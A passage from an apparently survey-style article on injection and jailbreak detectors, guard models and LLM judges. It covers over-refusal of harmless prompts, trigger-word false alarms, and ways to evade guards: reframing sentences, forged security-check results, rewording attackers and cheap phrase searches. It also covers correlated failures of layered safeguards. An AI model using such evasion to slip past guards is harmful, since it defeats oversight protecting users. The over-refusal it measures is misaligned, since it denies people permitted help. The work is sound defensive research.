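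Chat models had already shown the same weakness when deciding what to refuse. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of 250 harmless prompts, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", the model reacting too strongly to particular words. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, produced 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful by having a language model rewrite harmful requests.

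Classifiers tend to over-block text that resembles the attacks in their training data. General guard models are trained to detect harmful subjects, so words like "ignore" rarely cause false alarms. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged at most 3.5% of NotInject's sentences, however many trigger words these contained. But on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard flagged 23% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 20%.

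### Seven detectors on four kinds of text

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors. They trained three of them on about 27,000 prompts: a logistic regression that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four came ready-made. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI look for injections, while Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B have broader aims. Shire and Kim fixed each detector's threshold before running it on four kinds of text:

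- **Ordinary text:** 3,918 injections and harmless prompts held out from the data used for training.
- **Attack-like harmless text:** 1,472 prompts. Of these, 872 came from three public collections and touch on subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions. The team wrote the other 600 to resemble injections, for example as security lessons or advice on designing safeguards.
- **Disguised attacks:** 405 injections with altered characters.
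- **Shifted text:** 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, and 1,998 in an altered format, such as inside a block of structured data.

The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5, or with the detector's own verdict if it gives no score.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary text | Public harmless prompts flagged | Team-written harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
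|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46% | 33% | 97% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% | 99% | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31% | 48% | 99% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% | 91% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 24% | 10% | 48% | 22% |

DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary set, but it flagged nearly a third of the public prompts about security and related subjects. Wrong labels can't explain this, because when two people independently checked 200 of the attack-like prompts, one doubted that three of them were harmless, and the two disagreed about only one prompt.

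Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the over-blocking, because the two broader classifiers flagged less of the attack-like set than the detectors the team had trained. ProtectAI's detector doesn't fit this explanation well. It caught 86% of the ordinary injections, compared with 37% and 42% for the broader classifiers, but flagged a smaller share of the public prompts than either of them. Training on injections can therefore produce a detector that rarely blocks public prompts of this kind, although ProtectAI's still flagged 41% of the prompts the team wrote.

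Vocabulary alone can cause many of the false alarms. Shire and Kim also tested a fixed list of keywords and patterns, with no training. It caught only 3.5% of the injections and flagged none of the harmless prompts in the ordinary set, but it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

The logistic regression shows how a trained detector can come to do the same. It computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

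where $x_i$ measures how prominent a word or word pair is in the prompt, $w_i$ is the weight that training gave it, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Among the largest weights are those for "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18) and "system" (5.11). Suppose that a prompt would have a raw score of −2 without the words "tool", "internal" and "system", and that each has an $x_i$ of 0.25. Together they add 4.2, which raises the final score from 0.12 to 0.90.

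This sum ignores word order except within word pairs, so it can almost never distinguish an order to the model from a question about how to guard against one. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to change a legal assistant's role scored 0.85. Terms for systems, tools or context appear in 39% of the public harmless prompts, and terms for overriding instructions in 23%. DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 can use word order, but they make similar errors. Shire and Kim suspect that the two models rely on similar cues, though they did not inspect the models' internals to check.

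### Why no threshold removes the false alarms

Adjusting the threshold did not fix this for the three detectors Shire and Kim had trained. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary text while flagging at most 10% of the public attack-like prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-alarm rates on those prompts were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The figures for the two language models are averages of five training runs, and none of those runs got as low as 10%.

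The limit on F1 is fairly loose, since a detector that raises no false alarms on ordinary text can miss 9.5% of injections and still have an F1 of 0.95. Even so, DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate on the public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 22.6%.

In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 62.8% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks a score of at most 0.1 and 32.1% a score of at least 0.9. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore release only the 5% or so in between. Real injections also score above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to release many of the remaining false alarms would also let attacks through.

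For each training run, the team chose the threshold with the best F1 on a separate set of prompts. For DeBERTa-v3, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but performance hardly changed because so few scores fall between those values. Rescaling the scores to better estimate probability didn't help either, since it keeps the prompts in the same order.

### Why hard negatives fixed only one set

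Because raising the threshold failed, Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives (harmless prompts with security-related language) to the training data and retrained both language models.

| Harmless prompts flagged | DeBERTa-v3 before | DeBERTa-v3 after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

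The added prompts closely resembled the team-written test prompts, though they weren't copies. The detectors probably learned to recognise that style and subject rather than the difference between an injection and a discussion of one. The false-alarm rate on public prompts did not fall steadily as the team increased the pool from 100 examples to 419, so the pool's size wasn't the problem.

Unlike the hard negatives, many of the public prompts contain explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a character. Attacks often begin the same way. Before the hard negatives were added to its training data, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public prompts with explicit instructions and 25% of those without. Training on lessons about security does little to teach a detector that a role-play request can be harmless.

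DeBERTa-v3 also flagged prompts at different rates depending on their source, with 37% flagged from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. This may be because OpenAssistant and Dolly, unlike LMSYS-Chat-1M, supplied some of the harmless training examples. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini reworded every harmless prompt drawn from public collections for training, whereas Shire and Kim describe no such step for most of the injections. The detectors might therefore have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of safety, which would make them more likely to flag messages that people typed themselves. Shire and Kim did not test this, or try hard negatives from the same sources as the public test prompts.

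A more thorough remedy is to train on matched pairs, as Kale and Vishwanath did with conversations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contains an injection, in most cases one found on a live website, and the other is the same page without it. They trained a small text detector to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(s^+,1) + \ell(s^-,0)\big] + \lambda \log\big(1+e^{\,m-s^+ + s^-}\big)$$

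where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the raw scores of the page with the injection and its clean copy, and $\ell$ is the usual training loss. The last term becomes small only if the attacked page scores well over $m$ higher than the copy, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Both pages have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, so a detector can't widen the gap by relying on those.

This detector flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of the clean copies of the test pages, depending on the format it read them in. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, flagged 13.8% to 15.1%, and GPT-5.5 flagged 19.1% to 21.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8% to 4.8%, but judging by the published accuracies, it missed a fifth to a quarter of the injections, compared with 2% to 8% for the small detector. However, the training and test pages came from the same process, as the hard negatives and team-written prompts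 did in PIDS-Bench, so the small detector's low false-alarm rate might not carry over to pages collected in another way.

### Changing one feature of a harmless prompt

In PIDS-Bench, the public prompts differ from ordinary ones in vocabulary, structure and source at once. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tried to separate the effects of such differences by changing one feature of harmless text at a time. They studied both separate filters, like the detectors above, and defences that train the protected model itself to ignore injected instructions. For the second type, they applied two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, each to a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model.

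To test the effect of position, the team put two unrelated harmless exam questions in one prompt. They counted a question as refused if they could not extract an answer to it from the output. The table shows results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | Extra training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
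| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data for these defences, injected instructions usually come after the real task, so a late position predicts an attack. The Mistral results are better evidence than the Llama 3 results that the models learned this pattern. For Llama 3, the prompt template put the second question in a separate block marked as input, and StruQ trains a model to treat such a block as data and ignore instructions in it. Ignoring a question there is therefore close to the intended behaviour. With Mistral, both questions were part of a single instruction to answer both.

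These large effects appeared in models retrained to resist injection, and the team did not test position on separate filters. The nearest comparison comes from PIDS-Bench, where DeBERTa-v3 flagged 38% of the attack-like harmless prompts in their original form. When Shire and Kim reformatted some of these prompts, it flagged 72% of those placed inside structured data, 80% of those padded with other text and 92% of those that followed an official-looking prefix.

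For trigger words, the clearest test took the 113 NotInject sentences with three such words each and deleted the words.

| Separate filter | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of the false alarms from ProtectAI's detector and most of those from Prompt Guard 2. They explain almost none of those from Deepset's detector, which also flagged about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts. Deleting words can leave a sentence ungrammatical, which some filters may treat as suspicious, so the test could understate the effect. Li and colleagues also report that a trigger word raises refusals by up to 50%, but that figure compares NotInject with a different set of harmless prompts.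 The retrained models showed smaller and less consistent effects on the same sentences. SecAlign raised the share flagged from 7% to 16% for Llama 3 and lowered it from 3% to zero for Mistral.

The evidence for topic bias is weaker. The team argues that defences trained on a narrow range of subjects work badly on others, and reports that the retrained models did worse on exams in science, mathematics and other fields, but it did not compare these results with performance on familiar topics. Three of the four average scores it gives for retrained models also match those from the two-question prompts, so they may include the effect of position. On the first question in each pair, which avoids that problem, MMLU accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. The models may have learned to treat unfamiliar subjects as suspicious, or the extra training may just have made them less capable.

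Topic has a clearer effect on separate filters. In PIDS-Bench, the logistic regression filter flagged none of the harmless medical texts but 25% of the harmless legal ones, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

### How one boundary causes both errors

A detector that relies on surface features produces more false alarms and more misses, because it blocks harmless text that has the features of an attack and lets through attacks that lack them. Moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

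ProtectAI's detector both flags harmless text and misses injections. Li and Liu found that it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences with two or three trigger words. It caught 89% of the injections in the PINT collection, but only 9% of those in BIPIA, where injections are hidden in outside content such as web pages. DistilBERT made both errors in PIDS-Bench, on different subjects. It flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, though this varied greatly between training runs, and caught only 44% of injections written in programming vocabulary.

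A model may also block harmless text because it is strict in general. Cui and colleagues tested 32 chat models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. This suggests that the models differ largely in how readily they refuse, rather than in how well they tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Adding harmless examples can also just make a detector more lenient, as some of Karne's hard negatives did. When Li and Liu raised the number of generated examples containing trigger words from 500 to 2,000, false alarms on NotInject fell from 25% to 7%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 81% to 71%.

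To reduce both errors, a detector has to use better evidence. Lek and colleagues built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose training loss depends on the whole text and not just on a single verdict word. It hides parts of the text $x$ and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Its score is an estimate of

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

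and it flags the text if $s(x)$ is positive. Every word contributes to the score, so a single alarming word has less influence. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of NotInject's sentences and 12% of PHTest's harmless prompts, about half of WildGuard's rate, with almost the same average F1 on six other test sets (84.9% and 84.8%). Llama Guard 3 flagged even fewer PHTest prompts, 5%, but its average F1 was lower, at 78.1%.

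### How often this happens in ordinary use

These tests concentrate on difficult text, so their false-alarm rates are much higher than they would be in most products. Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals. The rates also depend on how a test's prompts were chosen. OR-Bench's hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, which guarantees high rates for models like those. Shire and Kim chose their public prompts by subject, whether or not any detector flagged them. They still warn that the resulting rates don't predict a product's rate, which depends on how often its users write about such subjects.

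DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31.4% of the public attack-like ones. If 1% of a product's harmless requests are attack-like, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.5%. If 20% are, as might happen in a tool for security staff, it is about 7%. The overall rate looks tolerable in the first product, but people who ask about security still have nearly a third of their harmless attack-like requests blocked. Even a rate near 1% is a problem when attacks are rare, as the earlier example of a million requests showed.

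*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives figures for more ordinary prompts. In early 2025, Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, using 1,000 harmless prompts (mostly everyday questions and tasks) and 123 jailbreaks.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input |
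|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

The first two platforms blocked seven harmless prompts between them, all requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 131 harmless prompts, including 25 requests to review code and 95 questions about mathematics. The mathematics questions share little obvious vocabulary with attacks, so resemblance to known attacks may not explain every false alarm.

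## Language-model judges and the attack surface they inherit

Most of the errors described so far happen without anyone trying to mislead the classifier, but someone writing a request can also include text meant to mislead it. Adding a language model to check text therefore enlarges a product's attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can influence a system. How much the extra model helps depends partly on how many weaknesses it shares with the model it protects.

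### The inheritance argument

The argument that a guard inherits the weaknesses of the protected model has four steps:

1. The guard has to read text that the attacker wrote.
2. It turns that text into a verdict with a learned function much like the protected model's.
3. Functions of this kind misjudge some inputs, and an attacker can find those inputs by searching.
4. The guard is therefore a second target of the same kind as the first.

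Step 1 is hard to dispute for a guard that checks requests. A guard that checks answers is a less direct target, because the attacker first has to get the protected model to write the misleading text. Step 2 fits guard models and judges well. Llama Guard, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama model. Step 2 fits probes even better, because they read the protected model's activations. It doesn't fit a fixed list of rules.

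Step 3 is based on experience. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which attackers repeatedly broke published defences by adapting to each one, although the defences had looked robust against a fixed set of attacks.

The conclusion in step 4 implies that the same methods of attack work on both models, but not that the same text fools both. If the two models make different mistakes, the second can still stop most of what gets past the first.

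### What a guard can inherit

Developers train chat models to follow instructions in the text they read. A guard made from a chat model can inherit this behavior and may follow some of the instructions in the text it checks, including an instruction about its own verdict.

Two models may share a blind spot, which doesn't involve instructions, and both represent an unusually worded harmful request as if it were an ordinary question. That may be why Karne's indirect requests tended to get past both the guards and Gemma's own refusals.

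Gaps in training data can also lead to the same errors. If two developers train their models on the same public text, and that text contains no examples of some language or style of attack, both models may handle that language or style badly.

These causes have different remedies. A developer can train a guard to ignore commands in the texts it judges by including such texts in its training data, but this won't fix a blind spot. More varied examples can fill a gap in the data, provided someone has noticed it. A guard with a blind spot may need another kind of evidence, such as the protected model's answer. We can't tell which cause is responsible just from seeing two models fail on the same text.

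Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe results look most like a blind spot. They attacked Vicuna, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, using a program that searches for prompts likely to make the model comply. A probe on Vicuna's middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It blocked only 30 of 800 attack prompts, even though the search had optimised just 100 of them against that probe. The prompts that made Vicuna more likely to answer also made its activations look harmless to the probe.

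The same type of probe on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but it added little protection because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway.

### Guards that answer the request

Young found that two of the ten guard models sometimes behaved like the chat models they came from. They answered a harmful request, for example with a complete disinformation article, instead of giving a verdict. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. The rates are approximate because a program identified these replies by length and conversational style, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

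Young suspects that both models were general assistants before their safety training, and that some prompts bring back the old behaviour. A model trained from the start as a classifier might be less prone to this, but the experiment did not test this.

Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself writes new harmful text. That is true only if someone can see the guard's output. A product that keeps only the verdict must instead decide what to do when there isn't one. Treating unreadable output as safe lets the harmful request through, while treating it as unsafe blocks any harmless request that confuses the guard in the same way.

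Long inputs can also stop a guard from giving a verdict. *LongGuard* (2026) compared 15 guards on inputs of increasing length and identified WildGuard and a Nemotron guard as the ones prone to unreadable output. gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard performed best on long inputs.

### The same attacks on three kinds of classifier

In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether some designs are harder to mislead than others. They used five general models as judges (two from OpenAI's GPT series and three from the Chinese GLM series), two purpose-built classifiers (Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2), and Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI.

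A decision model answers questions for which the developer has defined fixed answers, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt. It returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. Saha (2026) writes in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI soon offered similar products.

The experiment covered four tasks: checking requests, detecting injections in the output of an agent's tools, choosing an agent's next action, and detecting phishing e-mails. Most tests had 100 cases per condition, and the team wrote 50 attack variants. Every system received the same attacker-written text, and the same thresholds turned probabilities into decisions. An attack succeeded if the system flagged a harmful case without the attack but passed it with the attack.

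The team also sent unaltered cases several times to measure how often a verdict changes when the input stays the same. In request checks, 1% of Jev's decisions changed, compared with 5% to 9% for the general models.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81–89% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 27% | 15% | 17% | 9–12% |
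| Flagged requests lost to the most effective added sentence | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
| Phishing e-mails flagged | 62% | 64% | 61% | 77–81% |
| Flagged e-mails lost to forged check results | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

Direct commands to the classifier and simple excuses for the request rarely worked in request checks. They got at most 1% of flagged requests past Jev and 6% past the general models. The general models' verdicts change about that often even when the text is unchanged.

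The most effective sentence left the harmful request in place but asked for a general explanation instead of practical help, without giving the classifier any command. With it, 56% of the requests that the GPT models had flagged passed. These may not all be errors, because a general explanation could be harmless. Li and colleagues did not check what a model protected by the classifier would have written in reply, so the figure measures changed verdicts rather than harm.

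Jev's resistance came with the most false alarms. It flagged 27% of the harmless requests, which come from a benchmark that pairs them with harmful ones on similar subjects. Li and colleagues think both results occur because Jev scores the harmful request wherever it appears in the message, while the general models score the answer that the message asks for.

### Forged evidence in phishing e-mails

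Jev was much easier to mislead about phishing. The team added fake results from an earlier security check to the e-mails. Such forgeries had got no requests past Jev, but combining two of them got 29% of the flagged phishing e-mails past it. Used alone, forgeries that included a verdict on the content worked on 10% to 24% of the e-mails, while those that included only a claim of authority worked on 3% to 5%.

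A possible reason is that a phishing detector has to weigh many clues, such as the sender, the links and the tone. A genuine report that an e-mail had passed a security check would be relevant there, but it would help little in judging whether a request for dangerous instructions is harmful. If this explanation is right, the forgery exploits how the model weighs evidence, and training the model to ignore commands would not prevent it. The comparison rests on one collection of e-mails, so the result may not hold for other tasks that need an overall judgment.

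The purpose-built classifiers were not safer as a group. One sentence about the purpose of the e-mail made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, the highest attack success rate in the study. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and made the general models miss at most 28% of the phishing they had caught. Llama Guard is not a phishing detector and caught only 52% of the e-mails before the attack, so we can't infer from this result how the sentence would affect its usual moderation tasks.

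The same sentence had the opposite effect on another of the company's classifiers, Prompt Guard 2, which went from flagging about two thirds of injections to all of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training, since a classifier trained to find injections can treat any sentence about the input as a sign of an attack.

The team also tested how much searching an attacker needs to do. A simple program added phrases from a list of nine, one at a time, and kept those that moved the score towards a pass. It had at most eight tries per request. Out of 50 requests, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra. When it could see only the decision, it got 4 past Jev and 14 past GPT-6 Astra, so hiding the scores gave no clear protection. The search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents. The phrases came mostly from attacks on language models, so Jev would probably look less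 robust against phrases chosen for it.

### Judges on answers from attacked models

Guards also have to judge answers, and attacks change what answers look like. Researchers often use automated judges too, to decide whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, with human judgments. The team ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used a separate judge, StrongREJECT, to flag answers as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and found only 1,437 harmful.

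On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, the four classifiers were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. One of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's answers, depending on the attack.

This result measures how the classifiers perform on difficult answers, so it doesn't mean that they are close to guessing on all answers. The sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had already flagged, which leaves out nearly all the plain refusals and other easy cases. It also over-represents answers that StrongREJECT misjudges, and similar judges may make the same mistakes.

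A search can find a judge's errors even if nobody intends it to. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the test, varies a prompt slightly, collects up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. With so many answers, the one it keeps may be a harmless answer that the judge misclassified. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful after the team corrected for the judge's false positives.

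The classifiers also made many of the same mistakes. Three of them judged 51% to 59% of the answers correctly overall, but only 17% to 30% when the other three classifiers had all been wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been the same in both cases. For some types of request, the classifiers agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected them.

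### How much a one-label output protects

A common objection to the inheritance argument is that an attacker can make a guard do much less than other language-model systems. A jailbroken chatbot can write pages of harmful instructions and a hijacked agent can send e-mails, but a guard that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" can do neither.

Restricting the guard's output to a label limits the damage the guard itself can do. It also prevents the behaviour Young observed, in which guards wrote the harmful text themselves. But an attacker who wants to get a request past the guard needs only a wrong label, and restricting the output doesn't make that harder to obtain.

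Jev is a good test of this because it can't write text. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions across a broad set of questions, while repeating the same input changed only 0.17%. Li and colleagues changed a far smaller share on request checks, where Jev was hard to mislead, so how easily it can be misled depends heavily on the type of question.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *DecisionRobust* after testing 30 model configurations. Models' relative resistance to attacks depended on the task and the type of attack, and models that resisted small changes to the text did not necessarily resist injections. Many attacks that seemed to succeed no longer counted as successes once the team checked that the altered text still had the same correct answer, so attack success rates published without such a check are probably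 too high.

### Getting one text past two models

Another objection is that an attacker has to fool both models with a single text, which must look harmless to the guard but still get the protected model to understand and answer the request. Fewer texts meet both conditions than meet either one, so the combination should be harder to attack than either model alone.

How much harder a guard model makes an attack depends on the type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated attackers against Vicuna, with and without an 8-billion-parameter guard that checked both requests and answers. They made 300 attempts per condition, three for each of 100 harmful requests.

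| Attacker | Success with no safeguard | Success with the guard | Typical number of prompts tried per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounds the request with stock sentences | 74% | 3% | 720 |
| Language model that rewrites the request | 22% | 19% | 24 |

The objection holds for the stock sentences, which made Vicuna comply but which the guard recognised as part of a jailbreak. The guard made little difference against the attacking language model, which rewrote requests into versions that the guard classified as harmless and Vicuna still answered. The attacker also used only a thirtieth of the tries.

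The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because attacks on a protected Vicuna started from the prompts that had worked best on the unprotected one and then searched further. Still, a team that had tested only the stock sentences would have reported that its guard let through 3% of attacks. Rewording can serve both of the attacker's purposes, as Karne's indirect requests did, and a guard much smaller than the protected model may be unable to decode disguised requests that the larger model can.

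### Errors that do not transfer

A related objection is that models don't make exactly the same errors, so text made to fool one may not fool another. There is good evidence for this when a program has optimised the attack against one model's parameters. Most of the optimised suffixes that fooled Leong's DeBERTa classifier failed on Llama Guard 3. Lan and colleagues found that optimised changes to images transferred weakly to many models, even when they had optimised them against several models together.

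Attacks that work through meaning seem to transfer better. For example, one sentence changed more than half of the decisions of both GPT models. But these attacks don't always transfer. The sentence that caused Llama Guard to misclassify phishing made Prompt Guard more likely to flag it. A company could use such differences by combining the two kinds of classifier.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who can send many requests to the real product. This attacker doesn't have to guess whether an attack on one model will work on another, and can keep changing the text until it passes every check.

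### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several safeguards together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent protections reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion. The calculation multiplies the failure rates of the individual layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

For two layers that check the same text, with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both miss is

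$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10% and the misses are independent, $\rho$ is zero and both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. The second layer then catches only 45% of the attacks that got past the first, although it catches 90% of all attacks.

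Two layers' misses can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other and they share no design. Suppose 400 of 2,200 attacks are difficult. Each layer catches every easy attack and misses each difficult one with a probability of 55%, independently of the other layer. Each layer then misses 220 attacks (10%), and both miss $400 \times 0.55 \times 0.55 = 121$ (5.5%), which gives a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that two models share a blind spot.

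In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two Claude models as judges on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions. They both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same actions. Misses by the OpenAI and DeepSeek judges had a correlation of 0.27 if sending an action to a human reviewer counted as catching it, and 0.50 if it didn't.

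Combining a judge with a layer of 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the Claude judges, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. This fits the inheritance argument, since a list of text patterns has little in common with a language model.

The rules missed 53% of the actions in a collection they were not written for, which covered cloud systems and similar subjects. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that matches none of them, and Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. On a collection from another research team, every layer missed most of the harmful actions, and the misses of the rules and the judges were no longer close to independent.

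Making one layer more accurate may not improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past both the original rules and any group of three judges.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlations when the attacker adapts. They protected Vicuna with seven safeguards: the guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that varies the request slightly and takes the majority response. The attacker that uses stock sentences attacked each safeguard separately.

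Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but much of this reflects differences between the requests rather than shared weaknesses. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, regardless of the safeguard. When the team attacked Vicuna twice with no safeguard, the successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. After the team adjusted for these differences, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

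Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard blocked nearly everything this attacker tried, so it had few failures that could overlap with another safeguard's. The low correlations therefore don't show that its blind spots are unusually different. The guard failed much more often against the attacker that rewrote requests.

These correlations can't be used directly in the formula because the attacker wrote a different text for each safeguard. They measure whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards, not whether one text gets past both. The team therefore also attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard, the attacker succeeded on 57.3% of requests against the other six together, compared with the 47% predicted by counting the requests on which all six had failed separately. The best of the six alone allowed 64.7%, so adding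 the other five reduced the attacker's success by only about seven points.

With the guard included, the attacker succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 3% against the guard alone. The seven safeguards together also refused 83% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone and 8% for Vicuna without safeguards. They refused 23 harmless requests that none had refused separately.

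## What theory proves about a filter weaker than the model it guards

Tests can cover only the classifiers and attacks that someone has built. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove limits that hold for every classifier of a given kind. Their papers usually call the classifier a filter. Some of these proofs concern policies that no algorithm can apply perfectly, and others concern filters with much less computing power than the model they protect.

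### Why no algorithm can judge every program

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, argued that filtering is a computer security problem that better machine learning won't solve. The team distinguished rules about form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for doing harm. A filter can check rules about form exactly, but it can't always apply rules about meaning correctly, because the text it judges may be a computer program.

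Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete the user's files. Someone submits a program that runs another program, Q, in isolation and deletes the files once Q has finished. The submitted program breaks the policy only if Q finishes. We could therefore use a filter that was always right to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

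*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that when a model can output any string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always gives the right verdict. For an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs.

Those outputs may almost never occur, though. A filter could store the correct verdict for a finite list of outputs that make up 99.9% of a product's traffic, and block everything else. It would miss no forbidden outputs and wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, although no general method can construct it if the policy is undecidable. Real products also limit output length, which makes the set of forbidden outputs finite. A perfect filter therefore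 exists in principle, and Glukhov's team accepts that its undecidability result doesn't strictly apply.

### Encoded answers and answers in pieces

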